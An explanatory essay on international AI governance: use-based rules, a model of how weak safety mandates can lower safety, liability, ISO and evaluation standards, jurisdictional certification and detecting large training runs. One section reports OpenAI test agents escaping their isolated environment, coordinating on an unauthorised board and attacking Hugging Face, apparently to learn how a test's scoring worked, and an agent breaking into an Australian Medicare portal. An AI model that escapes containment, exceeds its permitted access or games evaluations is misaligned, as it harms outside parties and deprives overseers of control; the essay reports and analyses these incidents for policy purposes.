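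China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and changed products before that date. The regulator's draft of December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It would have made providers remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours, and have a person take over if a user mentioned suicide. Shortly before the final rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable custom human-like agents, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). The companies could still train the models behind those agents. China also blocks many foreign websites, which gives it more control over online services than most governments have.

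Governments may postpone rules on use even when they could enforce them. The EU's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to begin in August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. Until the hiring rules apply, job applicants in the EU must rely mainly on ordinary employment, equality and data protection law.

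### The case for regulating uses instead of models

Supporters of rules on use argue that a model's danger depends on what people do with it. The same model's mistakes are a nuisance in a grammar checker but can kill patients in a cancer clinic. Medical and aviation regulators already know their fields, and a rule on clinics doesn't burden a company that makes grammar checkers.

Australia chose this approach in its National AI Plan of December 2025, which dropped earlier proposals for mandatory guardrails and relied on existing privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety laws. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the plan because AI has such diverse applications, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared the plan to regulating drones with road rules.

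In EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), Greg Sadler, the lead author of a report that drew on 64 experts, objected more specifically that no regulator was responsible for the risks of general-purpose models. He agreed that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices, but compared making Australian businesses responsible for flaws inside a developer's model to making drivers install their own airbags. A hospital can compare a tool's diagnoses with its doctors' own, but it has no practical way to find out whether the underlying model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and little reason to try.

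### How a weak duty on the customer can lower safety

A rule on use may also change how the developer behaves. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this with a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it, like the one in Toronto. In the simplest version, they move in this order:

1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
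2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level *g*, which costs it *g*².
4. The specialist raises the safety level to *t*, which costs it (*t* − *g*)².
5. They sell the product for *t*, because customers pay more for a safer one.

Either firm can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are

developer: *t*/2 − *g*²

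specialist: *t*/2 − (*t* − *g*)²

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 of safety, because any more would cost more than it would earn. The developer supplies 0.25 for the same reason. Total safety is therefore 0.5, and each firm earns about 0.19.

Suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49, which is lower than the product's current level, and places the duty on the specialist alone. The developer can then supply no safety at all, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist spends 0.240 to earn 0.245, so it stays in business. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the final product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

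A somewhat weaker requirement does more damage. The table applies the formulas to several rules, again with an equal split.

| Minimum for the specialist | Minimum for the developer | Developer supplies | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
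| 0.40 | None | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | None | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1.00 | None | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the two firms split revenue equally, a minimum safety requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. Below that range, the developer earns more by contributing its share, and above it, the rule requires more safety than the firms would have supplied without one. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms receive part of the revenue, some weak minimum lowers safety in this way.

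A strict rule on the specialist alone does raise safety in this version of the model. The last two rows reach the same level of safety, but in the first the specialist earns nothing, and any extra cost would drive it out of the market. When both firms have duties, both earn more than they would without regulation. Each would gain if both invested more in safety, but neither can trust the other to do so unless the law requires it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

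In the model, safety is a single quantity that either firm can supply, and nobody has shown that a real developer has reacted this way. Only the employer can interview witnesses before it fires someone, and the developer has thousands of customers outside California, so SB 947 is unlikely to make the developer cut its own tests. A developer seems more likely to do so if most of its customers have a mild duty to run tests that it could have run itself.

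### How liability passes costs back to the developer

Liability law can give the developer a reason to take care even when the safety rules apply only to its customers. Under US negligence law, an injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused foreseeable harm. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, supplied a well-known test of reasonable care. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose an extra round of tests costing $2 million would cut the chance of $100 million in injuries from 5% to 1%. The tests would prevent

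(0.05 − 0.01) × $100 million = $4 million

in expected harm, so a developer that skipped them would be negligent by this test.

A patient injured by an AI tool might sue the hospital. The hospital could then try to recover the money from the Toronto firm, and the firm could try to recover it from the developer. Contracts can block that last claim, since developers often limit their liability to customers. But even a remote prospect of lawsuits can affect the developer, because insurers may charge more to cover a risky model and customers will then pay less for it.

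The patient may also be able to sue companies further up the supply chain directly. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant sue Workday, which sells hiring software, as an agent of the employers that used it. In Florida, a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son formed an attachment to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. In 2025 the judge also let her pursue Google, on the theory that it had helped supply a component of the product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was liable.

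Negligence law works poorly for very large harms because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $50 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $10 billion. The developer expects to lose only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Courts also often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, and it may be hard to prove that a particular flaw in a model caused an injury.

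The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes some of these obstacles for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product even if people only use it online. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume the defect. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination, so the applicant in Madrid couldn't use it.

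The directive also lets people claim against companies in the EU for harm caused by defective products made elsewhere. Suppose a Spanish hospital uses a diagnostic device from Toronto that contains the San Francisco model, and a defect in the model injures a patient. The patient can claim against the Toronto manufacturer, the developer as maker of the defective component, the company that imported the device, or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, if it has one. If there is no importer or representative, the company that stores and ships the device can be liable. These European companies therefore have a reason to ask foreign suppliers for test results and promises of compensation.

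A model that people use over the internet may have no importer or shipper, which makes the representative more important. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still responsible for it.

### Harm before a model has any customers

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on OpenAI's own tests, so rules on employers and hospitals had no bearing on the attack. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking skills in an environment that should have been isolated. In Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, one expert describes an agent finding a vulnerability, obtaining credentials and moving through several systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and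 files on a board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

The new EU directive would not have helped, even if the victim had been a European individual, because it applies only once a product is on the market or in service. Negligence law doesn't require a sale, so Hugging Face could have argued that OpenAI owed outsiders reasonable care during tests. But a lawsuit would have come after the attack and depended on losses that Hugging Face could prove. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised stricter isolation, limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. OpenAI also warned that other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon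 have similar abilities.

A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website without anyone noticing. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model without the usual safeguards for public use. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to parliament, says the agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It got the server to carry out instructions sent through a public form, then read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

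OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff noticed the email about a day and a half later and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. At a parliamentary hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

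### What Australia could do about a foreign developer

Australia could repair its own systems, question the company and consider a prosecution. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon flew to Sydney and apologised on 6 October, but that Sam Altman declined to appear. An Australian committee cannot in practice compel a witness in California to attend. Officials also could not enter OpenAI's offices to examine the model, or order the company to stop the tests, so they had to rely largely on OpenAI's account of what the agent had done.

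Australia's computer-crime laws can cover conduct abroad that has effects in Australia, so the main obstacle to a prosecution was intent rather than distance. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), said an agent has no legal personality and cannot hold intent. A prosecutor would have to prove that the people or company behind it had intent or knowledge, which is very hard if they neither directed nor foresaw what it did. In November the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

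Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thought Australia should prosecute anyway and said a developer could prevent such attacks by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Disconnection would work for many tests, but this agent's task was to find information online. OpenAI could still have restricted which sites it could reach and what it could send to them. An argument that the developer failed to take precautions fits negligence better than a crime that requires intent. Australia would then have to show a loss, however, and its ministers described the impact as minor.

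The government now wants a law that doesn't depend on intent. A review recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence for developers whose models engage in harmful conduct, if the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It also announced mandatory duties for every frontier company that wishes to operate in Australia. As Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains, companies would have to

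- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks; and
- adapt as standards change.

A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government expects to introduce the law in 2027 but has not published a draft or said which companies the law would cover.

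Less than a year after deciding to rely on existing laws, Australia was thus planning to regulate development as well. The breach was not the only cause. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had announced the change of course in a speech on 15 July, nearly two months before OpenAI reported the breach. In the speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, he also said that no government could "press pause" on AI.

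Penalties could make future incidents harder to discover. Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI reported it, and a company that fears prosecution may search its own records less thoroughly. The review therefore also recommended exploring limits on how officials can use what companies disclose. Compulsory reporting would help only if the regulator could check whether a company had omitted anything, which is a reason to combine it with independent evaluations.

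Australia has power over OpenAI mostly because OpenAI wants to do business there. Australia could probably secure prompt incident reports, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome, but its market is probably too small to secure a long halt to training. Even if OpenAI left the Australian market, its agents could still reach Australian websites.

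## How international standards are made and become binding

A developer that dislikes Australia's rules can stop selling there, but a requirement shared by several countries is harder to escape. The developer cannot avoid it by moving from one of those countries to another, and complying does not put the developer at a disadvantage to competitors who must also comply.

### What changes when several countries have the same rule

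In the earlier example of a ban on a dangerous kind of training run, the ban prevented 100 runs at home and companies moved 60 of them abroad. Suppose 50 of those 60 had gone to countries that now adopt the same ban, and companies manage to move half of the 50 on to somewhere outside the agreement. The number of runs that reappear is then

10 + 25 = 35

and leakage falls from 60% to 35%. It would fall further if companies could not find another country with enough chips and electricity, and few countries have enough for frontier training. An agreement needs those few much more than it needs a long list of members.

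Armstrong and colleagues' race model shows how a minimum safety standard affects competition. In the two-team example, the leader has a capability of 0.7 and the follower 0.5, and each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. Without a rule, the chance of disaster is 80%. If both teams must have a safety level of at least 0.3, the follower can score at most 0.2. The leader can match that score with a safety level of 0.5, but if the leader were any more careful, the follower could overtake it. The chance of disaster therefore falls to 50%.

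| Safety level the rule requires | Chance of disaster if the rule binds only the leader | Chance of disaster if it binds both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | about 90% | 50% |
| 1 (complete safety) | about 20% | 0% |

The weak rule does harm when it binds only the leader, but it lowers the risk when it binds both teams. The leader also wins under either shared rule, so its government can make the race safer without giving it up. This assumes that both teams obey, which is a lot to assume of rival states.

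### How ISO writes a standard, and what ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO writes AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in a committee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country, including those of the United States and China. A member proposes a project, a working group of experts drafts the text, and the national bodies comment and vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 bodies voted, 11 could block it. The process usually takes about three years.

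ISO/IEC 42001, which the two organisations published in December 2023, is the best-known product of this committee. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must

- write an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what;
- assess the risks of its AI systems and choose how to treat them;
- consider how those systems may affect individuals and society;
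- compare its safeguards with a list of 38 controls and justify any that it leaves out; and
- audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct failures.

Private auditors check this and issue a certificate, normally for three years with yearly visits. Anthropic has held one since January 2025.

The standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities. In principle, the imaginary San Francisco developer could keep its certificate while selling a model that can break into hospital networks, as long as it had followed a documented procedure for assessing and accepting that risk. A government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous therefore has to test the model. The certificate is still useful, because a company with no record of who approved a release will have trouble explaining an accident.

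Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar point about ISO 27001, an information security standard that helped companies organise their compliance with the GDPR. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages security, whereas an AI standard would also have to cover how a model behaves, and a model may respond badly to a question that nobody tried before certification. They propose a machine-readable label to accompany each AI system, like the nutrition label on food. It would include at least measures of bias, energy use and the origin of the training data. The label could spare companies a lot of duplicate paperwork, but none of these three items shows whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

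### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

A large customer can make its suppliers follow a standard. Wasi and colleagues give the example of the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. A US presidential order and the purchasing rules that followed made the list a practical requirement across the software industry, without a treaty. If Britain, Canada and Japan each bought only models that had passed the same hacking test, a developer could run the test once and show the result to all three. Such purchasing rules wouldn't affect a developer that doesn't want government customers.

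The European Union gives standards legal force in a different way. The European Commission asks two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard that matches the requirements of a law. If the Commission accepts the text, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators must assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise. Companies may comply in other ways, but most would rather use the standard than have to prove that their own method is good enough.

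In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards for high-risk uses such as hiring, and they missed the deadline. They could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because it lets an organisation judge risk by its own objectives, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The gap is larger for frontier developers, because there was no harmonised standard for general-purpose models by the end of July 2026 (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The EU's code of practice partly fills this gap, but it gives no presumption of conformity, and legislators have removed the Commission's power to make it apply to everyone.

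World trade law can also turn a voluntary standard into something close to an obligation. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on relevant international standards, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If its rule serves such an aim and follows the standard, other members must presume that the rule does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Peru used the agreement against the EU in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a species found mainly in European waters, but an international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a qualifier. Peru won, and the EU changed its rule.

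A government could similarly defend an AI testing rule by pointing to an ISO standard. But the agreement could work against safety. If ISO published an undemanding test and the EU required a harder one, an exporting country could challenge the EU's test, and the EU would have to show why ISO's was inadequate, which it probably could for a serious risk. The agreement applies to goods, so it might cover a robot with a model inside but not an online subscription to the same model. Because the WTO's appeal court stopped working in 2019, a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing.

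### Common tests from the government institutes

A shared rule that says "test for hacking ability" achieves little if each country tests differently. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts. An evaluator who gives it one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. One who gives it ten independent attempts and counts any success will report

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

for the same model. The evaluators could also differ over which tools the model may use, or how long it may work.

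A network of government AI institutes is trying to remove such differences. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

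By February 2026 the members had agreed on eight principles, which Britain's AI Security Institute lists in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these principles, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also test in several languages, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. The members had not settled how much to publish about dangerous abilities, or how to test a whole system of models and tools instead of a single model.

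AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network finished its first guidance document in July 2026. The guidance advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, and getting the best performance from a model. It is a suitable basis for a shared requirement but still some way from being one, because it does not set a result that a model must achieve before release, and the network has no power over developers. The network's members also have different aims. The American institute, CAISI, said in February that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026).

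Some governments want to build on this work. On 9 November 2026 nine states, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by common technical standards. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) gives the network a role in making results comparable. It also says that signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and that developers will be able to shut models down even during training and internal use, which goes beyond anything in ISO/IEC 42001. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce their promises.

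Interest in comparable tests extends beyond the network's members. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), with contributors including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and Western academics, recommends coordinated safety evaluations and verification. American and Chinese officials planned to discuss sharing methods for testing advanced AI when their leaders met in November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Testing methods are among the easier things for rival governments to share, because both can use the same test without agreeing on what to do about the results.

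### Certifying countries, as civil aviation does

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to put trade pressure behind common rules. They call it jurisdictional certification, and it would work as follows:

1. States create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for how a government oversees AI developers.
2. Each member writes the standards into its own law and enforces them.
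3. The organisation audits the member's laws and enforcement, and certifies the jurisdiction if they are good enough. It does not license companies or models.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions.
5. Members may also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

The organisation could make the two trade measures conditions of certification. A country would then lose its certificate if it bought cheap AI from a neighbour that had failed certification. A developer that moved to an uncertified country would lose customers and access to chips. A government that relaxed its rules to attract developers would put all its AI exports at risk.

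Civil aviation already works roughly this way. The Chicago Convention of 1944 set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. ICAO sets minimum standards for matters such as pilot licences and aircraft maintenance. Member states must accept each other's licences and airworthiness certificates as long as the issuing country meets those standards. Since 1999, ICAO has audited whether governments oversee their airlines properly. It cannot fine anybody or ground an aircraft, so other states impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration has done its own assessments of foreign regulators since 1992, and airlines from a country that fails cannot start new services to the United States. The EU publishes a list of airlines that are banned from flying there.

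In 2015, ICAO's auditors found that Thailand's regulator had not properly checked the airlines it had certified. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, ICAO published a formal warning in June, and the United States downgraded Thailand in December. Thailand created a new aviation authority and made its airlines go through certification again. ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until April 2025. Thailand reformed because its airlines and tourist industry needed access to foreign airports, and no foreign inspector had to take over a Thai company.

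This is harder to do with AI. Officials can turn away an airliner where it lands, but a model's answers arrive over the internet. A country can forbid direct sales of an uncertified model, much as the EU can, but a ban on goods whose supply chains contain AI would be very hard to enforce, because customs officers cannot tell whether a Korean engineer used an uncertified model to design part of a car. A workable version would probably cover models and the cloud services that sell them, but not most goods.

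Auditors also know what a competent aviation regulator does, because governments have had decades of accidents to learn from. AI regulators have much less experience to draw on. Even a highly rated regulator can miss a fatal flaw, as the FAA did when it approved Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Certifying a jurisdiction provides direct evidence about its inspectors but only indirect evidence about its AI models.

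The largest difference from aviation is which countries would be under pressure. The countries with the biggest aviation markets have mostly restricted airlines from smaller ones. Frontier AI developers are mainly in the United States and China, so an AI organisation would have to be willing to fail one of those two, and other members would have to give up that country's models. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in November that the United States opposes any global regulation that could control or restrain AI and will not allow it, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports. Without the United States, the EU, Japan and others could still set conditions for their own markets, but they could do much less to keep chips from countries that fail.

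The United States is more willing to form a club around supply chains. The declaration that VOA describes commits it and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. This partly resembles the trade side of Trager and colleagues' scheme, but without the safety standards. If the same countries later agreed on standards for developers, they would already have a group in which to coordinate their export rules.

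### Licensed private regulators

The ISO and aviation routes both rely on governments to have enough experts, and few governments do. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators instead. A government would choose an outcome, such as a low rate of accidents or no unjustified discrimination in hiring. Private firms would develop ways to achieve it and apply for licences, and the law would require AI companies to buy the services of a licensed firm. The government would audit the private regulators against the chosen outcome and could withdraw their licences.

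The private regulator could write its own requirements, take automatic samples of a system's decisions, and penalise violations, so it would do more than an auditor who checks a company against a fixed list. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures cannot turn their aims into technical rules fast enough, while industry standards leave choices about values to unelected people. In their scheme, elected governments choose the outcome and specialists compete over how to achieve it.

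Private regulation could also produce shared rules without a treaty. Suppose one private regulator held licences in Canada, Japan and Spain. If the three governments agreed to recognise the same examination, an arrangement known as mutual recognition, the Toronto firm that makes the hiring tool could be examined once and sell in all three countries. A country could still ask for unusual requirements, but it would probably pay more for the service, which would give governments a financial reason to align their rules.

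In a regulatory market, companies may choose the most lenient regulator they can find. Shipping has long used a similar arrangement. Many governments let private classification societies inspect the ships that fly their flags, and the shipowner chooses and pays the society. The tanker *Erika* held a valid certificate from an Italian society when it broke up off Brittany in 1999, and French courts later held the society partly responsible for the oil spill. Governments responded by supervising the societies more closely and inspecting more foreign ships in port. Regulatory markets would need similar checks, and the government would need some experts of its own to carry them out.

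The proposal suits outcomes that people can count. Each year, a government can compare private regulators by the rate of discriminatory hiring among the companies they oversee. It can't compare them this way for a catastrophe that has never happened, because careless and careful regulators would both report zero until one happened. For frontier models, governments would have to judge private regulators by how well they test, which again requires agreed tests. Clark works for Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate, though he and Hadfield say the scheme will not work in all circumstances.

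### How far national rules already match

Mutual recognition is easier if national rules are already similar. Schwab and colleagues looked for similarities among what they call AI middle powers, which have significant markets or influence but no frontier developer. They read the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of 19 countries and the EU, as these stood on 30 July 2026, and recorded every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

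Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions cover at least three of the subjects, and 11 cover all four, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding. Two of those six, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law, apply to the company that built the model. The detailed findings include the Korean provision, although the abstract says that no binding duty of this kind exists outside the EU. Ninety of the 136 provisions allow the party under evaluation to do the evaluating.

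The content of the tests matches even less well. Most instruments name a kind of test but set no threshold and don't define failure. Only two provisions in the sample call for human uplift testing, which measures how much more people can do with a model than without it, for instance towards making a weapon. Definitions of which models a rule covers also differ, with 15 jurisdictions using a verbal description and only two using a threshold or an official's decision.

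These counts are a rough measure because they treat a sentence in a strategy document and an article of a statute as one provision each. They also leave out the United States and China and predate Australia's plan of November 2026 for mandatory duties on frontier companies. Still, based on these counts, international drafters can probably take the list of subjects more or less as given and concentrate on the tests a model has to pass. Schwab and colleagues add that countries can fill many of the gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement.

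### What governments and companies would choose

Governments won't necessarily align their rules, even if it would be efficient. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game in which each side anticipates the other's next move. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or try to evade the rule, the government decides whether to pursue the evaders, and the companies may finally leave the market. Meanwhile, countries compete for investment, and companies play them off against each other. According to the article, governments and companies have to balance two risks. If rules are easy to avoid, companies exploit the differences between countries, but if every country enforces its own rules strictly, the world market breaks up.

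Lancieri and colleagues foresee four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries keep different rules and tolerate some evasion | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the United States |
| International harmonisation | Governments align their rules through treaties, mutual recognition or joint rulemaking | Reviews of company mergers |
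| Unilateral imposition | Companies follow one powerful jurisdiction's rule everywhere | Apple's worldwide change to USB-C chargers after an EU law |
| Global fragmentation | Countries insist on their own regimes, and companies make separate products or leave | China's controls on training data and foreign AI |

They consider worldwide harmonisation unlikely in the short to medium term, because AI is too closely tied to security and industrial policy, and they doubt that EU rules will spread on their own. They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and cooperate where the benefits are clear. Events in 2026 have mostly matched this 2025 forecast. Nine states signed the Paris text, ten joined the American supply-chain declaration, and 29 founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July, according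 to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026).

Despite this fragmentation, common tests and mutual recognition among friendly countries look feasible, since they save companies money and no government gives up much. But the fragmentation makes a certification scheme that could shut American or Chinese models out of foreign markets look unlikely for now.

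### Slow drafting, company influence and weak texts

ISO's three-year process is too slow for frontier AI. A developer that finished a new model every 120 days would finish nine while the committee worked on one standard. A partial solution is for the standard to contain only the stable parts, such as the duty to test, the format of the report and who may see it, while a technical body updates the tests. Wasi and colleagues recommend standards in modules and versions for this reason. A group in the AI consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency, also prepares "zero drafts", early texts on testing and evaluation that it then submits to the private standards process, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* explains. This could save some time at the beginning, but national bodies would still have to comment and vote.

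Companies have a lot of influence over standards because they employ many of the people who understand the subject and can afford to send them to meetings for years. Wasi and colleagues warn that large companies can turn a standard into a trade barrier by tying it to their own tools or making compliance too expensive for small competitors. Lancieri and colleagues instead fear that companies will bring about worldwide harmonisation around very weak rules. The EU pays for consumer, environmental and labour groups to take part in European standardisation, although national bodies still have the votes. Limiting what the committees decide would also help. Engineers are well placed to say how to measure a model's ability to help with a biological attack, but a legislature should decide how much of that ability the public should tolerate.

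Texts that need wide agreement tend to be weak. For example, the Paris Declaration says that developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and in practice the developer will have a lot of influence over when that is. A weak shared minimum can still be worth having, as it was in the race model. Countries can also agree on a minimum and require more at home, if trade law allows it. A small group can start with a stricter rule and let others join later, but a standard from a closed group gets less support under the WTO agreement, because WTO judges have said that an international standard must come from a body open to all members.

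### Countries left out of the drafting

Poorer countries have had little part in writing these texts. Kenya is the only African member of the institutes' network. The Council of Europe's AI convention is the first binding treaty on AI. Schwab and colleagues report that 11 non-member states helped negotiate it, none of them African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers of the responsible committee only in 2025, after the text was final.

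This matters less for preventing a dangerous training run, since none of these countries could host one soon. But a shared rule can hurt them. If certification required a well-staffed AI regulator, a small software firm in Accra that only adapts a model from San Francisco could lose access to foreign markets because Ghana had no money for inspectors. An international body could avoid this by certifying countries without frontier developers on simpler terms, and by relying on the country where a developer trained its model for evidence that the model is safe. The Paris Declaration's planned public repository of test methods and results would also help, because a regulator in Sierra Leone, which signed the declaration, could read evaluations it could not afford to repeat.

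Countries that feel excluded can also join another organisation. Ethiopia is a founding member of the one in Shanghai. That organisation's aims include safe and fair AI, so it need not become a way to avoid safety rules, and both groups could adopt the same tests. But if the two drew up incompatible requirements, developers could choose between them, as they can between the national rules that the shared rule was meant to replace.

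## Whether states would keep an agreement and whether anyone could check

An international rule achieves little if some of the countries bound by it keep training AI models in secret. Koonin expects that some would, because inspectors would have nothing physical to inspect, states would have strong motives to cheat, and the public would not give up the benefits of better AI for long. The strength of each objection depends largely on what an agreement forbids.

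### How hard it is to hide a frontier training run

Koonin thinks AI development is harder to detect than nuclear or biological weapons programmes. Enriching uranium takes large plants that satellites can see. A biological weapons programme can fit into a laboratory, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a government that vaccinates its own people in advance leaves traces. Koonin says a credit card and a cloud account are enough to train a capable AI model. He writes that an outside observer could not tell the training of a model with 70 billion weights from weather forecasting.

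That is much less true of a frontier model. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a state secretly plans one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a reasonably efficient developer gets 40% of that in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip contributes

10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

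and the run needs

(5 × 10^26) / (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 160,000 chips

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the servers, network and cooling roughly doubles that. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the run needs about 225 megawatts, about as much as 180,000 average American homes. The state would have to obtain the chips, connect the site to a large power supply and get rid of heat that infrared cameras can detect from far away.

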